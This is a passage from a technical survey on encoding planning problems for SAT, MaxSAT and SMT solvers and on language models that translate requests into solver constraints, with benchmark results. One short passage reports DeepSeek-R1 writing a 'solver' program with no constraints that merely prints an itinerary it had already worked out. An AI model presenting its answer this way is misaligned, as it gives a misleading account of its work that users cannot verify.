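These rules still allow a plan that ships the bug. The agent starts patching at minute 0 and starts deploying at minute 26, when the old code still counts as tested. At minute 30 the patch ends, the bug counts as fixed, and D (the current code is deployed) is false. At minute 31 the deployment ends and makes D true, so the goal holds although the agent deployed the old code. To prevent this, the encoding adds clauses that keep the two actions from overlapping, such as

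$$\lnot \text{patch}_i \lor \lnot \text{deploy}_j \lor (\tau_j - \tau_i \geq 30)$$

for every *i* ≤ *j*, and a similar clause for a patch that starts after a deployment. If no two of the three actions may overlap, the shortest plan takes 55 minutes. A deadline of one hour is the single clause τ₃ ≤ 60, and with a deadline of 50 minutes the formula is unsatisfiable.

Shin and Davis also cover quantities that change continuously while the agent does something else. In one example, an agent must deliver 5 gallons of water to a place 100 feet away, using two 4-gallon buckets and a slow tap. The agent runs 1 gallon into one bucket, puts the other under the tap, and delivers the first while the second fills. The round trip takes 40 seconds, exactly the time the tap needs to supply the other 4 gallons. The whole plan takes 70 seconds.

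The scheme compares every step with every earlier one, so the formula grows with the square of the number of steps. *Temporal Planning with Clock-Based SMT Encodings* (Rintanen, 2017) replaces these comparisons with stopwatches. An action resets its stopwatch to zero, and its effect occurs when the stopwatch reaches the right value, so each clause refers only to neighbouring steps. Actions that can't overlap can share a stopwatch, and the standard test problems typically need only a few dozen. Rintanen also lets one step record several earlier effects. If three actions start together and take 1, 2 and 3 minutes, the formula needs two time points instead of four. With both changes, the planner solved dozens more of the standard test problems than earlier SMT-based planners.

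The pattern method also works for durations. Cardellini and Giunchiglia's planner solved 168 of 190 problems, while the best search-based planner solved 131 and the next-best satisfiability-based planner solved 98.

### Preferences

A plan may break a preference if necessary, but not a rule. MaxSAT therefore divides the clauses into hard ones, which every solution must satisfy, and soft ones, each with a weight. The solver finds a solution with the highest possible total weight of satisfied soft clauses.

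Take the coding agent at horizon 4, with the original formula and the rule against deploying unfixed code as hard clauses. The team has three preferences:

- The fix should be live by time 3 (D₃, weight 4).
- The agent should not deploy in step 2, when the engineer on call is away (¬deploy₂, weight 3).
- The agent should not patch in step 0, when a colleague is still editing the code (¬patch₀, weight 2).

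| Plan | D₃ | ¬deploy₂ | ¬patch₀ | Weight satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| patch, test, deploy, wait | yes | no | no | 4 |
| patch, test, wait, deploy | no | yes | no | 3 |
| patch, wait, test, deploy | no | yes | no | 3 |
| wait, patch, test, deploy | no | yes | yes | 5 |

Plans with a fourth action satisfy preferences with a total weight of at most 4, so the best plan waits first and misses only the first and most important preference, which has a weight of 4. A solver can prove that no plan loses less. To have the fix live by time 3, the agent must patch in step 0 and deploy in step 2, so the first preference conflicts with each of the others. Its weight of 4 can be split into 3 for the conflict with the second preference and 1 for the conflict with the third. Every plan loses at least those amounts, for a total of at least 4.

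If the team wants the fix live by time 3 even at the expense of its other two preferences, the weight of that preference must exceed the other two combined. A weight of 6 would be enough, and the best plan would then be patch, test, deploy, wait. Choosing the weights is part of stating the problem, and a solver can't detect badly chosen weights.

Soft clauses also keep an impossible wish from making the whole problem unsolvable. In a scheduling example from *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, a user wants one job to start at time 0, although two other jobs must run before it. Encoding this wish as a hard clause would rule out every schedule, whereas violating a soft clause only adds its weight to the penalty.

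Exact MaxSAT solvers prove that their answer is the best possible, though only for the given horizon. *Enhancing Local Search for MaxSAT with Deep Differentiation Clause Weighting* (2025) deals with local search solvers, which look for a good answer in limited time but don't prove that it is the best possible.

MaxSAT can also improve an existing plan. A planner may return a strict sequence even though some of its actions could run in any order or at the same time. *Execution Flexibility in Automated Planning* (2026) describes using hard clauses to keep the plan valid and soft clauses to remove as many ordering requirements as possible. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) does the same for plans built from task breakdowns, where the breakdown requires some orderings to stay.

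Constraint programming handles many of the same requests in a different input language. Its variables have finite ranges of values, and it includes ready-made constraints such as "these values are all different" or "these time intervals don't overlap", each with its own deduction procedure. A single no-overlap constraint can replace all the pairwise clauses for jobs that share a machine. CP-SAT, a solver from Google, combines these procedures with clause learning. It creates true-or-false variables for statements such as "job 3 starts by minute 12" and learns clauses about them from failures. It can also minimise a quantity such as cost or finishing time. CP-SAT works with whole numbers, so users have to express prices in cents, for example. It suits scheduling problems best, where the actions are known and only their times and resources have to be chosen. When the solver also has to choose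 the actions, someone still has to limit how many it can use, by setting a horizon or in some other way.

### Counting plans

A MaxSAT solver returns one best plan, but a user may want to know what other plans are possible. Speck and colleagues count plans using compiled formulas. A program can use the same formulas to find actions that occur in every plan or in none, and to draw plans uniformly at random. An action that the domain's author expects to be useful but that occurs in no plan points to an error in the domain description.

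Counting plans is generally much harder than finding one. It is #P-complete, meaning as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of any propositional formula. Speck and colleagues therefore also propose a measure that takes less computation, based on "facets", which are actions that occur in some plans but not in all. To check whether an action is a facet, a SAT solver has to find one plan with it and one without it. If ten actions are still optional for a trip, and choosing the early flight leaves only four of them optional, that choice has settled 60% of them.

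In tests on 1,094 problems, the search planner K* handled 351 and the counting method 335 when plans could be no longer than the best known length. When plans could be 50% longer, the counting method handled 170 and K* 112. Some problems then had more than 10²¹ plans, far too many to list.

### Known ways to break down a task

Hierarchical planning breaks down tasks using recipes called methods. A plan must follow these methods, so a sequence of actions that reaches the goal another way isn't a valid plan.

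Suppose the coding agent's task is to release a working version. One method is to patch, test and deploy. Another is to revert to an older version that is known to work and deploy that. The encoding gives the task three positions for its subtasks:

$$\text{release} \rightarrow (\text{patch}_1 \land \text{test}_2 \land \text{deploy}_3) \lor (\text{revert}_1 \land \text{deploy}_2 \land \text{idle}_3)$$

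Each position holds exactly one subtask or action, and the usual clauses for preconditions, effects and unchanged facts connect neighbouring positions. If a subtask has methods of its own, its position gets another row of positions below it. The planner expands this tree level by level until the solver finds a solution in which every position on the lowest level holds an action. The planner therefore increases the depth of the tree instead of the horizon.

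The frame axioms must let any fact change at a position that still holds an unexpanded subtask, because the formula doesn't yet contain the actions that will carry out that subtask. The requirement that every position at the lowest level hold an action applies only to the current attempt, so the planner can keep the other clauses when it adds a level.

*Towards Numerical TOHTN Planning with SMT-based HTN-SAT Encoding* (Togarepi, Quenard and colleagues, 2026) adds quantities to this encoding. Its numeric clauses have the same form as the budget clauses above, and another rule gives each quantity the same value at a position and at the first position below it. With the 6-dollar budget and no charge for reverting, the solver would have to choose the second method, which costs 3 dollars instead of 7.

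Togarepi and colleagues' planner, SibylSMT, uses the solver Z3. It solved 91 of 140 problems with a limit of ten minutes each. Aries, which combines constraint programming with SAT, solved 48, and the older planner Siadex solved 42. Only SibylSMT solved problems in all seven domains. Siadex still had the best speed scores in two domains, including Minecraft, where it scored 19.91 out of 20 against SibylSMT's 9.11. The team wrote the test problems themselves because no standard set existed, so the results mainly show that a simple extension of the SAT encoding is already competitive.

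### Unpredictable results

All these encodings assume that the planner can predict what each action will do. Suppose instead that the bug is in module A or module B, and the agent doesn't know which. As in the coin example, a SAT solver needs only one value that works, so it can return a plan that patches only A. Rintanen writes the requirement that the plan work in every case as

$$\exists P\; \forall Z\; \exists E\; \big(I_0 \rightarrow (T_0 \land \dots \land T_{n-1} \land G_n)\big)$$

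Here *P* stands for the action variables, *Z* for everything the agent can't control or doesn't know, and *E* for the remaining facts at later times. *I*₀ describes the possible initial states, each *Tₜ* contains the rules for one step, and *Gₙ* is the goal. The formula is true if there is a plan that, for every contingency, has an execution that reaches the goal. For the two modules, the plan has to patch both.

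A SAT solver looks for one assignment to all the variables, so every variable in its input has an implicit "there is" in front of it. The input can express "for all" only by listing the cases. A program could write one copy of the formula for each contingency, with the same action variables in every copy, but 20 unknown yes-or-no facts would require 1,048,576 copies. Solvers for quantified Boolean formulas (QBF) accept "for all" directly, but the problem they solve is harder.

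Planning under uncertainty moves from NP to the class Σ₂ᵖ, even when plans and executions have polynomial length. Checking a plan is no longer quick, because it requires showing that the plan works in every contingency, which is as hard as proving a formula unsatisfiable. Without a limit on length, the difference in complexity is even larger.

| What the agent can predict and observe | Complexity of planning |
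|---|---|
| Everything is predictable | PSPACE-complete |
| Outcomes vary, and the agent sees the whole state | EXP-complete (exponential time) |
| Outcomes vary, and the agent sees nothing | EXPSPACE-complete (exponential memory) |
| Outcomes vary, and the agent sees part of the state | 2-EXP-complete (doubly exponential time) |

The formula above is for an agent that observes nothing and must commit to one sequence of actions. An agent that reads tool results can do better, for example by running a diagnostic and then patching only the faulty module. Its plan has to branch on what it observes, and ten results with two possible values each can lead to 1,024 branches. The last row of the table generally covers agents that learn from tool results.

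Some restricted cases can still be encoded in SAT. Chatterjee and colleagues list every state and limit the agent's memory. In the simplest version, each pair of an observation and an action has a variable that determines whether the agent takes that action whenever it makes that observation. Further clauses require that the goal can be reached from every state the agent might get into. The resulting policy can contain loops, such as "run the download again until it succeeds". This method works only if there are few enough states to list. Geffner and Geffner showed in 2018 that, if the agent sees the whole state, SAT can also be competitive on a fairly broad class of problems whose states are described compactly rather than listed.

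Agents can avoid conditional plans by planning again after each result. The agent assumes an outcome for every uncertain action and solves an ordinary SAT planning formula, which gives a single sequence of actions. It takes the first action, reads the result, replaces the initial-state clauses with clauses for what it now knows, and solves again. In the example, the agent assumes that the bug is in module A, patches A and runs the tests. If they fail, the new formula contains the fact that the bug is in B, and the next plan patches B.

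Replanning works well if mistakes do little harm and the agent can always recover. But each formula assumes a known outcome, which makes a diagnostic look unnecessary, so the agent won't plan one even if it would avoid an expensive patch. Actions that the agent can't undo are a more serious problem. Suppose an agent has to move a database to a new server and delete the old copy, and the transfer sometimes corrupts the data. If the formula assumes a successful transfer, the plan can delete the old copy immediately afterwards. If the new copy is corrupt, no later plan can restore the data. A conditional plan would check the new copy first, because it has to reach the goal whether or not the transfer succeeds. With replanning, someone has to add that precaution by hand, for example as a hard clause that allows the deletion only after the new copy has passed a check.

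## Language models that write the constraints

Few people who need to book a trip or fill a roster know how to write clauses for a solver. A language model can act as a formaliser, translating a request in ordinary language into input for the solver, which then does the search.

*SATLM* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early version of this approach, divides solving a word problem into three parts: parsing the text, planning the reasoning steps, and executing them. In chain-of-thought prompting, a language model does all three by writing out its reasoning step by step. In SATLM, the model only parses the text, and the solver Z3 plans and executes the reasoning.

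In one of their examples, three friends have caught 339 Pokémon between them. Alex has 5 more than Stan, and Stan has 13 fewer than four times Adelwolfe's number. Reasoning step by step, the model used the same letter for Stan's number and Adelwolfe's, and concluded that Stan had 66. For SATLM it only had to write down what the text states,

$$a = s + 5, \qquad s = 4w - 13, \qquad a + s + w = 339$$

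and Z3 found *s* = 147. On word problems that call for several equations, SATLM got 69.4% right and chain-of-thought 46.5%. On a broader set of school problems it did no better than a model that wrote an ordinary program to compute the answer (71.8% against 72.7%), probably because many of those texts already give the steps in a usable order.

A solver can also expose a bad translation. If the constraints contradict each other, or allow two answers to a question that has only one, the translation is wrong and the system can decline to answer. In planning, multiple answers usually don't indicate an error, because most requests have many acceptable plans. If the model omits a constraint, the solver just has more possible plans.

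### From request to answer

Later systems keep this division of labour and add steps around it. *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* includes a scheduling example small enough to follow from start to finish.

1. The request. A user has six jobs, numbered 0 to 5, for one machine with time slots 0 to 7. Job 3 must run before job 1, job 2 before job 1, and job 5 before jobs 0 and 4. Each job also has a preferred latest start.
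2. Variables and rules. The language model lists what the solver has to decide and which rules apply. One natural choice is a variable $s_{j,t}$ for "job *j* starts in slot *t*", which makes 48 variables. The required orderings are hard rules, and the preferred times are soft rules with weights.
3. Code. The model writes a Python program that builds the clauses. "Job 2 before job 1" becomes $\lnot s_{1,t} \lor \lnot s_{2,u}$ for every slot *u* that is not earlier than *t*. That makes 36 clauses, but a short loop produces them all.
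4. The solver's answer. The program calls a MaxSAT solver, which returns the variables that are true.
5. Translation back. The program or the language model turns these into a schedule that the user can read.
6. Repair. If the program crashes or prints its answer in the wrong format, the model receives the error message and revises the code, here at most five times.

When GPT-5.5 worked out the schedule itself, it put job 1 in slot 2 and job 2 in slot 5, which breaks a required ordering. The MaxSAT program it wrote produced the order 3, 5, 4, 0, 2, 1 in slots 1 to 6. This schedule misses only job 1's preferred time, which no schedule can meet.

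An exact solver guarantees that its answer is the best possible one, but only for the clauses that the program built. The request for the six jobs also had a tie-breaking rule, which asked for the earliest of the equally good schedules. GPT-5.5's program left slot 0 empty, and moving every job one slot earlier would break no rule and miss no further preference. The answer is therefore optimal for the clauses but is not the one the user asked for. (The researchers accept any schedule with the lowest penalty, so they count it as correct.)

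### Choices without states

The six-job problem involves time, but it is not a planning problem of the kind Kautz and Selman encoded, because no job changes a fact that another job needs. The formula relates a fixed set of choices to each other and does not need to describe the world between steps. Choosing hotels, assigning workers to shifts and colouring a map are non-sequential in the same way.

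Non-sequential problems are easier for a language model to encode because it doesn't have to give every fact an initial value, write frame axioms or deal with an unknown horizon. Those were the parts of the coding agent's formula where one missing clause let the solver return an invalid plan. Success on non-sequential problems is therefore weak evidence that a model can encode actions with preconditions and effects. Most published work on language models that write constraints, including most of the work described below, is about non-sequential problems.

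### Travel requests

TravelPlanner, a test set from 2024, contains requests for trips within the United States. In one request, three people want to leave Atlanta for five days, visit two cities in Minnesota and spend at most $7,900. They need whole apartments whose owners allow parties, and they don't want to drive themselves. A plan has to name the transport, meals, attractions and accommodation for each day, chosen from a database of 3.8 million flights, about 9,600 restaurants and 5,100 places to stay. It also has to follow unstated rules, such as never visiting a restaurant twice and staying at least as many nights as the landlord requires.

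*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to turn these requests into constraints for Z3. Each city, departure date, flight, meal and so on has its own variable. The closest thing to a state is the city the travellers are in on a given day, but this follows directly from the chosen cities and dates. The request fixes the number of days, so the planner doesn't need to search for a horizon.

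The translation has two stages. The model first writes a list of instructions in English under nine headings, such as departure dates, restaurants and budget, and then turns each group of instructions into Python code. For a five-day trip to two cities, the dates $d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$ of the three journeys get the constraints

$$d_0 = 0, \qquad d_2 = 4, \qquad d_0 < d_1 < d_2$$

The prompts already contain much of the encoding. They include three complete requests with instructions, and human-written code for almost every kind of instruction. TravelPlanner's trips last three days with one city, five days with two or seven days with three, and the prompts include one example of each. For most requests, then, the model has to insert the right names, dates and amounts and add or drop some preferences, but doesn't have to invent an encoding.

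The table gives the share of requests for which the plan passed every check.

| Method | Language model | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct planning | GPT-4 | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Direct planning | o1-preview | 10.0% | – |
| Constraints and Z3 | GPT-4 | 93.3% | 90.2% |
| Constraints and Z3 | Claude 3 Opus | 93.3% | 93.9% |
| Constraints and Z3 | Mistral Large | 66.7% | 67.8% |

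Direct planning did badly because a plan has to satisfy all the constraints together. o1-preview, then OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, had all the necessary data in its prompt. Its plans met 79.6% of the unstated rules, counted individually, but only 15% of the plans met all of them. Having GPT-4 first summarise the request in a fixed format raised its result with Z3 to 98.9% on the validation requests and 97.0% on the test requests.

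All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the 10% is not a current figure. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the solver, because the successful pipeline's prompts included a carefully designed encoding and direct planning had no comparable help. A system without a solver, which used outside programs to point out errors in o1-preview's plans, had already reached 65%.

The prompts still work when reworded. GPT-4 succeeded on 86.7% of requests when GPT-4o paraphrased the prompts for each one. Hao and colleagues also tried four other tasks, giving the model a single travel example and a few lines about the new problem. GPT-4o's code gave the best possible answer in 92% of cases for both picking high-scoring coloured blocks and dividing work among robots, 100% for a tour of ten cities, and 72% for routing a warehouse robot. Each task had only 25 cases, and all four are non-sequential.

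Solving was rarely the bottleneck. On average, a request took about four minutes and cost 74 cents. Writing the code took nearly three of those minutes, and Z3 took 38 seconds. Z3 reached its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of requests.

For the trip from Atlanta, the pipeline found a plan within the budget. On the first day, the travellers spend 16 hours and 26 minutes in a taxi to Minneapolis, visit a sculpture garden and go out for dinner. On the last day, they spend more than 17 hours in another taxi. The travellers had asked not to drive themselves, but no constraint ruled out taxi rides this long.

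### Explaining why a request is impossible

If the constraints have no solution, the solver can return an unsatisfiable core, which is a subset of the constraints that already contradict each other. Suppose a user wants a two-night trip. A flight costs 180 dollars and the bus 60, while a five-star hotel costs 250 dollars a night and a simple one 80. The user makes four demands:

- budget: spend at most 600 dollars
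- stars: stay in a five-star hotel
- flight: travel by plane
- museum: visit a museum, which is free

The flight and the hotel together cost 680 dollars, so the budget, stars and flight constraints form a core. Giving up any one of them makes the trip possible. The trip costs 340 dollars with the simple hotel and 560 with the bus, and a budget of 680 would cover everything. Giving up the museum would not help, because it is not part of the core.

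To find a core, the program attaches a label to each constraint. The label is an extra true-or-false variable, and the solver receives "if the label is true, the constraint holds" together with the assumption that all labels are true. A clause-learning solver then learns from its failures as usual, until it derives a clause that consists only of negated labels:

$$\lnot \text{budget} \lor \lnot \text{stars} \lor \lnot \text{flight}$$

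These labels are the core, which may include constraints that aren't needed for the contradiction unless the solver does extra work to remove them. If a request has several separate contradictions, the core may contain only one, so the user may not see the next until they have fixed the first.

In the travel pipeline, the labels are short phrases about requirements such as a valid flight for the first journey. The language model receives the labels in the core as reasons for the failure. It can then search the database, for instance for cities that have flights on the requested date, and suggest a change to the request. The user accepts the change or explains what is wrong with it, the model updates the code, and Z3 runs again.

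Hao and colleagues tested this on 39 requests for international trips in Christmas week. All were impossible to satisfy, 27 of them for more than one reason. Simulated users either accepted every suggestion or refused to give up one particular demand. The table shows the share of requests that ended with a feasible plan, averaged over the simulated users.

| Version | Requests repaired |
|---|---|
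| Full system, up to 20 rounds | 81.6% |
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% |
| Users only agree or disagree, without reasons | 70.8% |
| Model doesn't see the core | 63.7% |
| No solver | 25.2% |

The last row somewhat exaggerates the solver's contribution, because without a solver the model had to propose all its changes in one round. The core itself added about 15 percentage points. On a second set of 12 altered TravelPlanner requests, it added only five points, or less than one request per simulated user.

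Users who refused to raise their budget got a plan 59.0% of the time, the lowest rate, while those who agreed to everything got one 89.7% of the time. But these figures count any change that led to a plan, even if a smaller change would have worked. If users can say how much each demand matters to them, a MaxSAT solver could find the set of demands to drop that matters least to them overall.

### Encodings with actions and time steps

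Three of the same researchers then built a more general system called LLMFP, for "LLM-based formalized programming" (Hao, Zhang and Fan, 2024, *Planning Anything with Rigor*). The only examples in its prompts are fixed ones from other tasks. The language model defines the goal, decisions and constraints, describes each variable in a structured list, and writes code for Z3. It then evaluates the result and revises the first step it marks as wrong.

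The LLMFP evaluation covers five non-sequential tasks and four sequential ones, so the two kinds can be compared. The table gives the average share of problems that each method solved optimally. In the rows marked "Z3 code only", the model received the same task information and was told to write a Z3 program, but without any of LLMFP's stages.

| Method | Non-sequential tasks | Sequential tasks |
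|---|---|---|
| Direct planning, o1-preview | 29.7% | 68.1% |
| Z3 code only, GPT-4o | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Z3 code only, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.4% | 0.0% |
| LLMFP, GPT-4o | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| LLMFP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7% | 91.8% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote correct encodings for non-sequential tasks by itself, but never for sequential ones. Typical errors included leaving unmentioned facts without an initial value, allowing several actions in a step, and failing to carry unchanged facts forward. With LLMFP, it did better on sequential tasks than on non-sequential ones.

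The reason is probably that LLMFP supplies most of the structure. For sequential tasks, its prompt contains a complete encoding of a logistics problem. This is its rule for loading package *p* into truck *k* at location *l* in step *t*:

$$\text{load}(p,k,l)_t \rightarrow \text{at}(k,l)_t \land \text{at}(p,l)_t \land \lnot\text{at}(p,l)_{t+1} \land \text{in}(p,k)_{t+1}$$

These are the precondition and effect clauses of the linear encoding from 1992. The example also requires exactly one action per step and sets unmentioned facts to false at the start. A ready-made function handles the facts that an action leaves unchanged, so the model doesn't write frame axioms. The model doesn't choose the horizon either. The code takes the number of steps as an input, which increases if Z3 finds no plan. The model only has to translate an English description of each action, which already spells out the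 preconditions and effects, and add the initial state and the goal.

When the researchers removed the stage that produces the structured list, GPT-4o's average on the sequential tasks fell from 87.5% to 0.1%. That stage's prompt also contains the example encoding, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the drop came from losing the list and how much from losing the example.

The sequential tasks included the blocks world and a version of it with meaningless names, in which a robot might "feast" a block from another that it "craves". o1-preview planned optimally for 88.4% of the ordinary problems but only 31.9% of the disguised ones. LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 93.0% of the ordinary problems and 98.0% of the disguised ones. Names make no difference to a solver, and the model only needs to copy them consistently when it translates the problem. GPT-4o was less consistent, and LLMFP's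 score with it fell from 96.2% on the ordinary problems to 77.7% on the disguised ones.

On the non-sequential tasks, o1-preview's main weakness was optimisation. It found an acceptable answer for 68.1% of these problems, more than twice as many as it solved optimally. In one task, a company buys coffee beans, has them roasted and ships the coffee to cafés at the lowest possible cost. Hao and colleagues tested whether the wording was the obstacle by giving o1-preview this task as a finished mathematical definition. Its share of optimal answers rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%, so most of the difficulty was in solving the problem.

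The coffee task also has rules that its description leaves out. For instance, a roastery can't ship more coffee than it has roasted, and without that rule the cheapest plan is to deliver coffee that nobody made. LLMFP therefore prompts the model to consider how each pair of decisions is related before it writes any code. Removing this stage lowered GPT-4o's result on the coffee task from 64.7% to 8.6%, but raised its result on the warehouse task from 72% to 90%.

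### Encodings with preferences

Newer models have the same trouble with optimisation, at least when they answer without a solver. The 2026 study that includes the six-job schedule tests four models on three kinds of non-sequential problem: scheduling, independent set and set cover. In independent set, the goal is to choose as many points of a network as possible with no two of them connected. In set cover, it is to choose the sets with the lowest total weight that together contain all required elements. Each kind has 25 problems in four versions, one without added preferences and three with different kinds of preference, for a total of 300.

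Independent set has a very short MaxSAT encoding. If $x_v$ stands for "point *v* is in the set", each connection between two points *u* and *v* gives one hard clause, and each point gives one soft clause:

$$\text{hard: } \lnot x_u \lor \lnot x_v \qquad\qquad \text{soft: } x_v$$

An answer counts as correct only if it obeys all the hard rules and has the best possible score, according to a reference encoding that the models are not shown. In the table, "program" means that the model wrote Python code to find the answer without a formal solver, and "planned MaxSAT" means that it first wrote an outline of the variables, constraints and preferences.

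| Problem | Model | Direct answer | Program | MaxSAT | Planned MaxSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent set | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 11% | 36% | 56% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 13% | 32% | 51% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 5% | 18% | 24% |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 6% | 15% | 20% |
| Scheduling | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 14% | 44% | 59% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 0% | 9% | 41% | 56% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 0% | 3% | 9% | 8% |
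| | Qwen3-Coder | 0% | 0% | 22% | 4% |
| Set cover | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 46% | 79% | 87% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 29% | 45% | 76% | 82% |
| | Llama 3.3 | 14% | 41% | 62% | 45% |
| | Qwen3-Coder | 17% | 25% | 49% | 29% |

MaxSAT without an outline beat direct answers and ordinary programs for every model and every kind of problem. The outline helped Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 on every kind of problem. It helped the two smaller models only on independent set and often hurt them on other kinds, perhaps because they made errors in the outline or could not turn it into working code. Outlines from other models gave inconsistent results. On one version of independent set, Gemini solved 84% of the problems with an outline by Llama and 44% with its own. On the next version, it solved 8% with Llama's and 40% with its own.

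Accuracy depended heavily on the preferences, which the averages don't show. With an outline and no added preferences, Gemini solved every independent set and set cover problem and 96% of the scheduling problems. With the third kind of preference, it solved 40% of the independent set problems, 80% of the set cover problems and 36% of the scheduling problems. GPT-5.5 fell even further on independent set, from 96% to 8%. Both models could encode the standard problem almost perfectly, and most of their failures came from encoding the user's preferences.

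The repair step could do little about this, because a program can encode a preference badly and still run without errors. The models received error messages but were not told when an answer was wrong, as in real use, where nobody has a reference encoding.

### Building the encoding in small edits

In the systems described so far, the model writes the whole program, or a large block of it, before anything checks the code. Szeider's MCP Solver, described in *Bridging Language Models and Symbolic Solvers via the Model Context Protocol*, lets an agent build the encoding in small pieces instead. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for connecting language models to outside tools, so any chat program or agent that supports it can use the solver.

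The encoding is a numbered list of items, each a small piece of code such as a variable declaration or a constraint. The agent has six tools: it can clear the list, view it, add an item, replace one, delete one, and run the solver with a time limit. After every addition, the MCP Solver checks the new code and returns either an error message or the current list, so the agent can replace a faulty item before adding others that depend on it. An earlier version had more tools, but the language model worked better with fewer.

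A setting determines whether the agent writes for a SAT solver, a MaxSAT solver, Z3 or the constraint programming language MiniZinc. The checks find errors in form, such as bad syntax or a missing call to the solver. To find errors in content, the agent compares the solution with the original problem. A separate review agent, which by default uses the same language model, then checks the solution. It receives only the problem, the encoding and the solution, so that the history of the attempt doesn't distract it.

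Szeider ran Claude Sonnet 4 five times on each of 20 problems, including timetables, a 16-by-16 sudoku, graph colouring and a round trip through several cities. None was a classical planning task. Szeider checked all 100 results by hand and found them correct.

Most problems needed only one or two calls to the solver, but token use varied widely. The agent used about 59,000 tokens on a carpet-cutting problem and 826,000 on placing points in a grid with no three in a line. Impossible problems also took more work. A university timetable took one solver call and 107,000 tokens on average, while a version with no solution took 4.2 calls and 427,000 tokens. When the solver finds no solution, it can mean either that the problem is impossible or that the agent's encoding is too strict, so the agent probably rewrites the constraints and tries again.

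The perfect score is limited evidence. Szeider developed the prompts by watching where the agent failed and adding advice, and did not test how many of the 20 problems Claude Sonnet 4 could solve without a solver. The reviewer approved all 100 results, all of which were correct, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would have rejected a wrong one.

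## When the constraints misstate the task

Suppose a language model describes the actions of the coding agent that has to patch a bug, test the code and deploy it, but omits that patching makes T ("the tests pass on the current code") false. An encoder using this description leaves out the clause ¬patchₜ ∨ ¬Tₜ₊₁ at every step. It also drops patchₜ from the frame axiom ¬Tₜ ∨ Tₜ₊₁ ∨ patchₜ, because the description doesn't list patching as an action that can make T false.

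With the correct description, horizon 2 has no solution. With the faulty description, T is true at the start and nothing can change it, so the agent can always deploy, and the horizon-2 formula has exactly one solution, which is to patch and then deploy. A planner that tries the horizons in order stops at this plan, and the agent deploys untested code.

The usual guarantees don't prevent this. The plan satisfies all 35 clauses, and no shorter plan exists. A program that executes the plan on the action descriptions accepts it, because they contain the same mistake of treating test results as if they never go out of date. A formally verified encoder would produce the same formula from those descriptions.

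The omission is easy to make because someone explaining the task would probably mention that deploying requires passing tests, but might not think to add that a patch invalidates the old test results.

### Which errors a solver exposes

Other mistakes in the same small problem have different consequences.

| Error | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | deploying doesn't need passing tests | patch, deploy |
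| Missing effect that makes a fact false | patching leaves T true | patch, deploy |
| Missing effect that makes a fact true | deploying doesn't make D true | no plan at any horizon |
| Incomplete goal | the code must be live, but the bug need not be fixed | deploy |
| Wrong initial fact | the bug is already fixed | deploy |
| Contradictory rule | the agent may patch only while the tests are failing | no plan at any horizon |

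Four of the six errors are silent, meaning the solver returns a plan and nothing indicates that it is wrong. In each, the description permits something the real task doesn't. A planner that looks for the shortest plan is likely to use such a gap, because skipping a necessary step makes the plan shorter.

The other two errors make the task as described impossible. That is easier to notice, but "no plan" can also mean that the horizon is too short or that the real task is impossible. An unnecessary restriction can also go unnoticed if it only makes the plan longer than it needs to be. Some errors do no harm. For example, if the description wrongly lists T as false at the start, the shortest plan is still patch, test, deploy.

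Wrong initial facts are a particular risk for agents that replan as they go. *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability* (2026) examines why formalisers failed in a game where an agent explores a house to find a coin. When DeepSeek-Flash had to stick to what it had observed, 96–97% of its failures came from giving the agent's old location in the problem file. Typically, the model had copied the initial location without updating it.

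### Calendars, trips and puzzles

Language models make such mistakes often enough that using a solver can lower their accuracy. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways for six models to attempt the same problems: answering directly, writing a Python program that finds the answer, and writing code for the solver Z3. The tasks were scheduling a meeting, planning a trip with direct flights, arranging to see several friends in one day, and solving logic puzzles, with 100 problems of each kind.

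Formalising the task did worse than answering directly in 15 of the 24 combinations of model and task (the paper's breakdown adds up to 16). Python beat Z3 code in 15 of 24, although Z3 has a built-in search and a Python program has to include its own. Models have seen far more ordinary Python than Z3 code in training.

Outside the easy calendar tasks, accuracy with Python on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was usually less than half that on the fifth with the fewest. Accuracy fell this much even though formalising should cope better with large problems, since the code grows roughly in line with the text while the number of possible answers grows exponentially.

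The travel pipeline and LLMFP did much better with a solver, but their prompts included worked examples of encodings. Amonkar and colleagues gave the models only the input and output format, so their results show how models perform without such examples. They tested models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which newer models have since overtaken.

The researchers examined 80 faulty programs by Qwen3 and GPT-5 to find the causes. Most of the errors in meaning, including 95% of Qwen3's, were constraints that the program included but stated wrongly. One program treated a start time as an end time, and another used 9:16 where the text required 9:18. Programs with such errors still run normally and print an answer.

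DeepSeek-R1 sometimes worked out a whole itinerary while reasoning and then wrote a program that contained no constraints and just printed the itinerary. Even if the itinerary is right, nobody can verify it by reading the program.

The mistakes can also be concentrated in one kind of rule. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had Gemma 4 31B write programs in answer set programming for 77 problems from seven domains. At the first attempt, every answer was right in six domains and wrong in the seventh, duty scheduling. Duty scheduling requires counting, because each day needs enough workers and each worker has a maximum number of shifts. The same model got 98.7% of all the problems right by reasoning step by step without a solver, compared with 89.6% using the solver and Sarkar's best repair method.

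### One extra sentence

Amonkar and colleagues' tasks have no actions with effects. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) tested planning itself in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, using the blocks world and the coin game with the whole map given in advance. They took 100 problems from each domain and added a handwritten requirement, averaging about 16 words, to each problem. A requirement could change the starting state or the goal, or restrict the actions or states a plan may contain.

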